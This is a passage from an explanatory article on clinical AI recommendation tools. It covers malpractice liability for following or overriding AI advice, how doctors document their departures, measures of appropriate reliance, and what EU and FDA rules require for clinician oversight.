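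Two other experiments come closer to Mrs. Doyle's case because they concern treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

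In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
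|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. But a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual one, so the low ratings in the second row combine objections to rejecting the advice with objections to the dose. Comparing the second and third rows separates the two, since both doctors gave 4,500 mg and only one had the AI's support. Americans rated the doctor with that support 1.22 points higher in 2020 and 0.42 points higher in 2023.

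The later survey used a different panel and slightly different wording, so the drop may not mean that Americans have become less impressed by AI. Still, the penalty for overriding looks smaller than the 2020 figures suggested. In 2023, even the doctor in the second row scored above the midpoint of 4. Ratings from German adults barely depended on whether the AI had supported the unusual dose, but its support raised ratings from German doctors by about three-quarters of a point.

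Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow standard advice and would overrule it only if they firmly believed another treatment offered a significantly better outcome. Mrs. Doyle's specialist agrees with the card about surgery, so she has no such belief.

### When the patient chose differently

Participants in both experiments didn't know what the woman with ovarian cancer wanted, so their ratings can't show how people would judge a doctor who followed an informed patient's wishes. Such a doctor has reason to worry because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's risk depends on how likely harm is and how likely a court is to blame the doctor if it happens.

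Suppose Mrs. Doyle has a 10% chance of serious harm with surgery and a 20% chance if she waits. If a court would blame the specialist for 20% of the harms after surgery, the specialist's risk of being blamed is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If it would blame her for 30% of the harms after waiting, her risk is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. A radiologist who is sure that the software is wrong expects her override to prevent harm, but the specialist expects hers to make harm more likely. A doctor who considered only her own liability would therefore push Mrs. Doyle towards surgery. For waiting to be no riskier for the specialist, her chance of being blamed if harm occurs would have to fall from 30% to 10%.

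The law gives her a way to do that, because the choice was Mrs. Doyle's to make. A competent adult may refuse an operation, and a surgeon who operated anyway would be acting unlawfully. The argument in court would therefore be mostly about what Mrs. Doyle knew. Berz explains that a doctor must disclose the alternatives and any risks a reasonable person would consider significant, and may be negligent if proper disclosure would have led the patient to choose differently. Mrs. Doyle's family would struggle to show this, since her specialist told her about the chance of a cure and the danger of waiting.

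Mr. Brandt's family would have a much better case. Dr. Hale never told Mr. Brandt that surgery might cure him, and the dismissed card proves that the tool showed Dr. Hale that option.

Error rates helped the radiologist because a high rate of false alarms explains why a doctor doubted a flag. They would do little to help Mrs. Doyle's specialist, who never doubted the card. Jurors might also hear that "the computer recommended surgery" and think she should have pressed Mrs. Doyle harder, whatever the law says about consent. Her best answer would be good evidence of their conversation.

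### When a doctor must explain a departure

Berz argues that a doctor isn't liable merely for declining to follow a tool that outperforms the average doctor. The tool may not outperform that particular doctor, and its average performance is weak evidence of how well it performs on a particular patient. She proposes that doctors should have a duty to follow the tool's output, or at least to justify departing from it, only under certain conditions.

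First, the tool must be lawful to use and suitable for the patient, which includes having regulatory approval and being used for its intended purpose. Second, an authoritative body must have endorsed it. Berz's main example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, though professional custom could eventually take the place of such an endorsement. Third, the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced this recommendation. A screen showing only "malignancy risk: 0.72" wouldn't be enough, but one that also showed the size and growth of the lump, the uncertainty, and whether the patient resembled those in the training data might be.

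Even then, the doctor may depart if she has a reasoned explanation. Berz lists informed patient refusal among the possible explanations for not using an endorsed tool. It ought to be at least as good an explanation for not acting on the tool's output, since a patient who can refuse a computer's analysis can surely refuse an operation. "Mere unease" is not enough, which would rule out Dr. Hale's private feeling about surgery in old age.

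Berz is wary of letting patients settle disagreements between doctor and software, because patients can't judge which is the better authority. That concern is right for a dispute over whether a shadow is a nodule or a rib, but it doesn't apply to a value-based departure like Mrs. Doyle's.

This proposal is for English law and covers diagnostic and predictive tools, but not generative AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, warns in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that case law has not yet clarified the standard for care delivered with AI. It expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, failed to use her own judgement, or disregarded the AI's known limitations.

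### Who is likely to face the claim

NHS Resolution describes AI as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks hospitals to report potential claims early. It thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the company that made the software. Product liability law may not cover harm that takes years to appear, which could matter for a slow-growing cancer. Clyde & Co adds that NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust stays responsible even if it hands part of the work to someone else.

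NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims arising from NHS work, including cases where staff used AI outside approved processes. That should reassure an NHS doctor about paying damages, though she would still have to account for her decision. But Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, warns in *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) that clinicians risk bearing all the legal responsibility when AI contributes to harm.

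The American Medical Association wants doctors, developers and healthcare organisations to share responsibility (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have partly achieved this by stopping developers and hospitals from blaming clinicians for failing to override the AI.

### What the note should contain

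A claim may arrive years after the decision, when nobody remembers the conversation and the software's log may be gone. Berz notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is much less time than many lawsuits take.

Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. In one English case Berz discusses, an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In another, the court did not hold a missing call log against the defendant, who had no duty to keep it. NHS Resolution now advises hospitals to document any reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations, so a hospital that keeps no record will find it harder to argue that it wasn't expected to keep one.

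Mrs. Doyle's specialist could write:

> The software recommends surgery, and I agree that it offers the best chance of a cure. I told her so, and said the cancer may grow while we wait. She declines for now: "I know it could get worse, but who would lift him?" The cancer is 9 mm, with no sign of spread. We will do a CT in three months, then discuss surgery again.

| What the family's lawyer might argue | What in the note answers it |
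|---|---|
| The specialist overlooked the recommendation | She mentions it and agrees with it |
| Nobody told Mrs. Doyle what she was giving up | The chance of a cure and the risk of growth |
| The specialist made the choice for her | Mrs. Doyle's own words |
| No competent doctor would have agreed to wait | The size of the cancer and the lack of spread |
| The specialist then forgot about her | The next scan and the plan to discuss surgery again |

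The fourth answer is the weakest, since an expert would still have to testify that waiting was defensible, though the expert could use the note to see the facts as they stood that day. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a fact can write a shorter note. For example, "Rib crossing a vessel, unchanged from film six years ago" would explain why Mrs. Doyle's radiologist rejected the right-hand outline.

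The hospital can save the rest automatically. NHS Resolution recommends recording which version of a tool was in use. Saving a copy of the card as the specialist saw it, and the error rates known at the time, would also help.

### The burden of writing it down

The specialist's note is 58 words long and takes a little over a minute to type, which is reasonable for a decision about cancer surgery. But Dr. Pike departs from 30 of every 100 medication recommendations. Thirty notes of that length would take him about 33 minutes, and he has 20 minutes for the whole queue. A hospital that required such notes for legal protection would pressure clinicians to accept recommendations, just as a slow "Decline" button does.

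NHS Resolution asks clinicians for their reasons both when they follow the software and when they override it, but typing a reason for each of Dr. Pike's 70 acceptances would make the queue unmanageable. As with confirmation steps, the length of the note should depend on how much harm the decision could do.

For frequent, lower-risk departures, Dr. Pike could record a patient's preference once: "Wants as few tablets as possible and accepts a higher risk of stroke. Discussed with her and her daughter; review in six months." The software could attach that entry whenever he declined a tablet for that reason, so each departure would take one tap. He would have to check that the preference still held, especially after a stroke or a fall. He would also have to write a new entry for each patient, because the same sentence in 30 people's records would suggest that nobody had asked them.

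Sometimes the specialist will have time to write only one line, even about surgery. That line should be the quotation, because "I know it could get worse, but who would lift him?" shows that Mrs. Doyle understood the risk and why she took it.

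## Testing whether a tool leaves clinicians free to disagree

A good note helps a clinician defend a departure she has already made, but if declining is so awkward that she accepts the recommendation instead, the log will show only that she agreed. To find out how often this happens, a hospital has to test the software on cases where the hospital knows that some recommendations should be declined.

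### Why override rates aren't enough

Most hospitals can already work out how often clinicians override a tool, but that rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians feel free to disagree. Clinicians may rarely override a tool because its recommendations are good, because they have stopped reading them, or because declining takes too long. If they override it often, they may feel free to disagree, or the software may be poor and they dismiss it out of habit.

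The override rate alone can be a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. In one intensive care study, reported in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode about 97% of both dose warnings and kidney warnings. Reviewers judged 44% of the dose overrides appropriate, compared with 88% of the kidney overrides.

Agreement is also hard to interpret because clinicians and software often reach the same answer separately. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) examined doctors' decisions about Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 61% of decisions, the doctor was right before seeing a correct AI suggestion and stayed right afterwards. A correct suggestion turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in only 8%. In 16% of cases, doctors disregarded a correct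 suggestion and ended up with the wrong diagnosis.

### Three measures

Researchers define *appropriate reliance* as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on it. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis argue that neither measure shows whether reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

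A better method compares the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names four possible outcomes when either the person or the AI starts out wrong, but not both.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
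| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

These counts give two percentages. *Relative self-reliance* is correct self-reliance divided by the sum of correct self-reliance and over-reliance. If a doctor is initially right in 20 cases where the advice is wrong, and keeps her answer in 15, her relative self-reliance is 15/20, or 75%. *Relative AI reliance* is correct AI reliance divided by the sum of correct AI reliance and incorrect self-reliance.

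Both percentages depend on each case having one right answer. A researcher who scored only the medical facts would count the decision by Mrs. Doyle's specialist as a failure to follow good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a broader standard, under which people should rely on advice that is "desirable or helpful". Surgery wasn't desirable to Mrs. Doyle, so this standard can allow for the specialist's decision, but a test still has to count such cases separately to show how clinicians handle them.

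A clinical test therefore needs three measures:

- *Correct advice followed* is the share of recommendations the clinician accepts when they are factually right and suit the patient.
- *Wrong advice rejected* is the share she turns down when they are factually wrong.
- *Unsuitable advice declined* is the share she turns down, or changes until they fit, when they are factually right but an informed patient wants something else.

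Suppose a hospital tries two treatment tools on the same 100 invented cases.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 80 that were right and suited the patient | 76 | 70 |
| Accepted, of 10 that were factually wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted, of 10 that were right but didn't suit the patient | 2 | 8 |
| **Agreement rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Correct advice followed | 95% | 87.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80% | 80% |
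| Unsuitable advice declined | 80% | 20% |

With Tool B, eight of the ten patients who wanted something else got the recommended treatment anyway, compared with two with Tool A. A test scoring only factual accuracy would not detect this difference. It would count 90 of the recommendations as correct, and clinicians accepted 78 of those with either tool (76 + 2 with Tool A, 70 + 8 with Tool B). They also rejected eight of the ten wrong recommendations with either tool, so the two tools would get identical scores.

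Partial acceptance of a recommendation needs its own scoring rule. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts a switch to a less wrong answer as good reliance in tasks that allow degrees of error. Treatment plans also allow degrees of error. If Mrs. Doyle's specialist kept the lung function tests but replaced the surgery with a later scan, the evaluation should count the surgery as declined.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

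*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used an unusually realistic simulation to measure how often doctors reject wrong advice. The researchers, at Imperial College London, asked 38 intensive care physicians to do a ward round of six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

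For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor. She then saw the AI's recommended doses and could change her own. She also said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion, and whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had made up the AI's recommendations. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first recommendation was always safe, so that everyone began with some trust in the system.

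Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion. The paper's abstract compares that 92% with the 29%, but the 29% leaves out requests for a senior opinion, so it is fairer to compare it with the 83%. Physicians changed their own doses in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's dose.

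Each physician had two cases in which the AI's recommendation was unsafe. In one of them, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind. Nearly all the physicians kept to their decisions, but two junior physicians who had meant to stop an unsafe recommendation allowed it to go ahead. Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of the 38 physicians, showed that they looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart, so an explanation panel may do little for a physician who already has doubts.

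Physicians on a real ward would probably stop fewer unsafe recommendations, because those in the study were under no time pressure and could stop a recommendation by saying so. Festor and colleagues add that the extreme doses they chose may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped.

They also acknowledge that "unsafe" is partly a judgement. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely given the same information. An independent panel of specialists had checked the scenarios, but a critic could still call the labels subjective or argue that an unusual dose would be right for some patients. This matters most for the recommendations labelled safe. Physicians stopped about 44 of them, and some of those decisions may have reflected reasonable disagreement.

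The researchers asked physicians separately whether they agreed with a recommendation and whether they would stop it, because a doctor can disagree with advice without thinking it dangerous. Mrs. Doyle's specialist, for example, disagreed with the recommendation for surgery but wouldn't have called it unsafe. A test that counted only the recommendations doctors stop as dangerous would have missed the specialist's disagreement.

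### A test with planted value conflicts

A similar experiment could measure all three kinds of response. Suppose a group of practices wants to compare Dr. Nolan's current medication queue with a new version that has the one-tap goals button and advances after any answer.

Each clinician would work through 40 invented patients. For 28 of them, the recommendation would be sound; for six, it would contain a planted error such as a wrong dose; and for the other six, it would conflict with what the patient wants. Real software is probably wrong less often, but fewer planted cases would leave too little to count. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. The wrong suggestions came after ten correct ones that established the system's credibility. This test could also open with a few sound recommendations.

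The value conflicts should come in matched pairs. Half the clinicians would see a man of 80 with high blood pressure who wants as few tablets as possible and accepts a higher risk of stroke. The other half would see the same man, except that he will take anything to avoid a stroke. The tool's advice to add a second tablet suits him only in the second version. If clinicians decline it equally often in both, they aren't responding to what he wants. The comparison would expose a group of doctors like Dr. Hale, who would get a perfect score for declining unsuitable advice because they decline it for everyone over 80. Before the test, a panel that includes patients should check that each planted conflict meets the conditions for a justified departure.

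Clinicians often have to ask what a patient wants, although the simplest way to tell them is to put a line in the record. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a language model playing a patient who answered only what they asked. A similar test could have a simulated Mrs. Doyle mention her husband only if the doctor asked about life at home, to show whether a treatment card makes doctors less likely to ask. Each consultation takes minutes, so this version would have to use far fewer cases.

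The same study shows why some clinicians in a test should work without recommendations. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they couldn't. Much of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may be due to the AI's influence, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

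In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This design would make a test of Dr. Nolan's queue unreliable, because recording a decision first may protect her judgement in a way the real screen doesn't. Comparing clinicians who see recommendations with a separate group who don't avoids the problem.

The practices would randomly assign each clinician to work with no recommendations, the current queue or the new one. Everyone would do half the cases with a throughput target and half without, in random order. The target should cover the whole batch, as it does in Dr. Nolan's practice.

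The test should also measure how long clinicians take to accept a recommendation, modify it, decline it on the facts, decline it because of the patient's goals, or put off the decision. A log can't show when a clinician made up her mind, so the researchers could end with a scripted task for each response, such as "Decline this tablet because the patient wants fewer pills, and arrange a blood-pressure check in a month." Timing should stop only when the alternative is in place and the record is correct. Otherwise a vendor could make declining look quick by moving the work to another screen.

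Suppose clinicians without recommendations choose the plan the patient wants in 80% of the value conflicts, with or without a target. With the current queue, they do so in 75% when there is no target and 50% when a target leaves them short of time. Neither the screen nor the target alone would explain the drop to 50%, so the practices could try relaxing the target as well as replacing the screen.

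The test would need many clinicians to give reliable results. With 30 clinicians per version and six value conflicts each, every version would produce 180 of these decisions, half of them under the target. If clinicians get about 70% right, the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be roughly 9 percentage points overall and 13 under the target. The actual margins would be somewhat wider because one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. Even with 90 clinicians in total, the test could detect a 25-point drop but not a five-point one. Cheaper volunteers wouldn't be a good substitute. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and they warn that such results may not carry over to the people who use a system.

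A simulation also leaves out scrutiny by managers. To test its effect, the researchers could tell half the participants that a senior colleague will see their individual agreement rates, and then show the colleague those rates. If these participants decline fewer unsuitable recommendations than the others, the practices' own performance reports may be discouraging clinicians from disagreeing when they should.

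The test is needed because clinicians may not learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that wrongly sorted invented patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those who weren't. The physicians treated the patients and could have learned from the results that all were equally sensitive. Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Doctors have even less evidence of a problem when a patient takes a tablet he didn't want and doesn't say so.

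Developers already invite clinicians to help design and test these tools. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of this kind and found that they addressed clinicians' autonomy only implicitly. A developer already watching clinicians use a prototype could, with little extra work, add a few cases in which they have value-based reasons to depart from the recommendation, although a small session would reveal only the worst problems.

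### What European law asks for

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including their "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation.

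Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to assess them, according to law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. That covers most imaging software and decision support that qualifies as a device. An ambient tool that isn't a medical device wouldn't count as high-risk for this reason.

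These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses. A system already on the market by its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore install a treatment card in early 2028 and keep using it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

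The rule may also change before 2028. The amendment lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate device law. A separate Commission proposal would regulate these products mainly under device law and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. According to the Council of the EU, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position on that proposal in early 2027.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override an output. It doesn't specify how long overriding may take or how it should compare with accepting, and it doesn't require anyone to measure the time or effort involved. Dr. Nolan's "Decline" button lets her override, so a developer could argue that the software complies. An assessor could reply that she can't oversee the software effectively if declining takes 25 seconds and her target allows 12. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying these requirements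 and could use them to ask for timings.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA sets four conditions for a tool to stay outside its device rules. The one closest to this question is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends describing in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from, and how well the algorithm performed. It also recommends that the screen show relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, such as missing test results, without overwhelming the clinician with detail.

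A developer could treat the patient's wishes as one of those unknowns. Mrs. Doyle's card might then have included the line "Patient's goals not considered". The guidance doesn't specifically call for this, but the line would have shown the specialist what the recommendation left out.

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the independent-review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Adding a second blood-pressure tablet isn't urgent, but Dr. Nolan's target gives her about ten seconds to read each item in her queue. One of the FDA's own examples of acceptable software assumes that the clinician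 has enough time to understand the guidelines behind the advice. Even if the developer states that assumption on the label, a practice can set a target that doesn't allow enough time.

Under the guidance, developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. This testing doesn't cover how hard it is to decline one, and the guidance isn't binding. Mrs. Doyle's specialist could have reviewed the basis for the surgery card thoroughly and found nothing wrong with it, but declining the card would have been just as slow.

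So neither regulator requires a test of how hard it is for clinicians to disagree with a tool, but hospitals can ask for one when they buy software. A contract could require the vendor to report the three measures with and without time pressure, along with the time each answer takes, and to repeat the test whenever it redesigns the screen.
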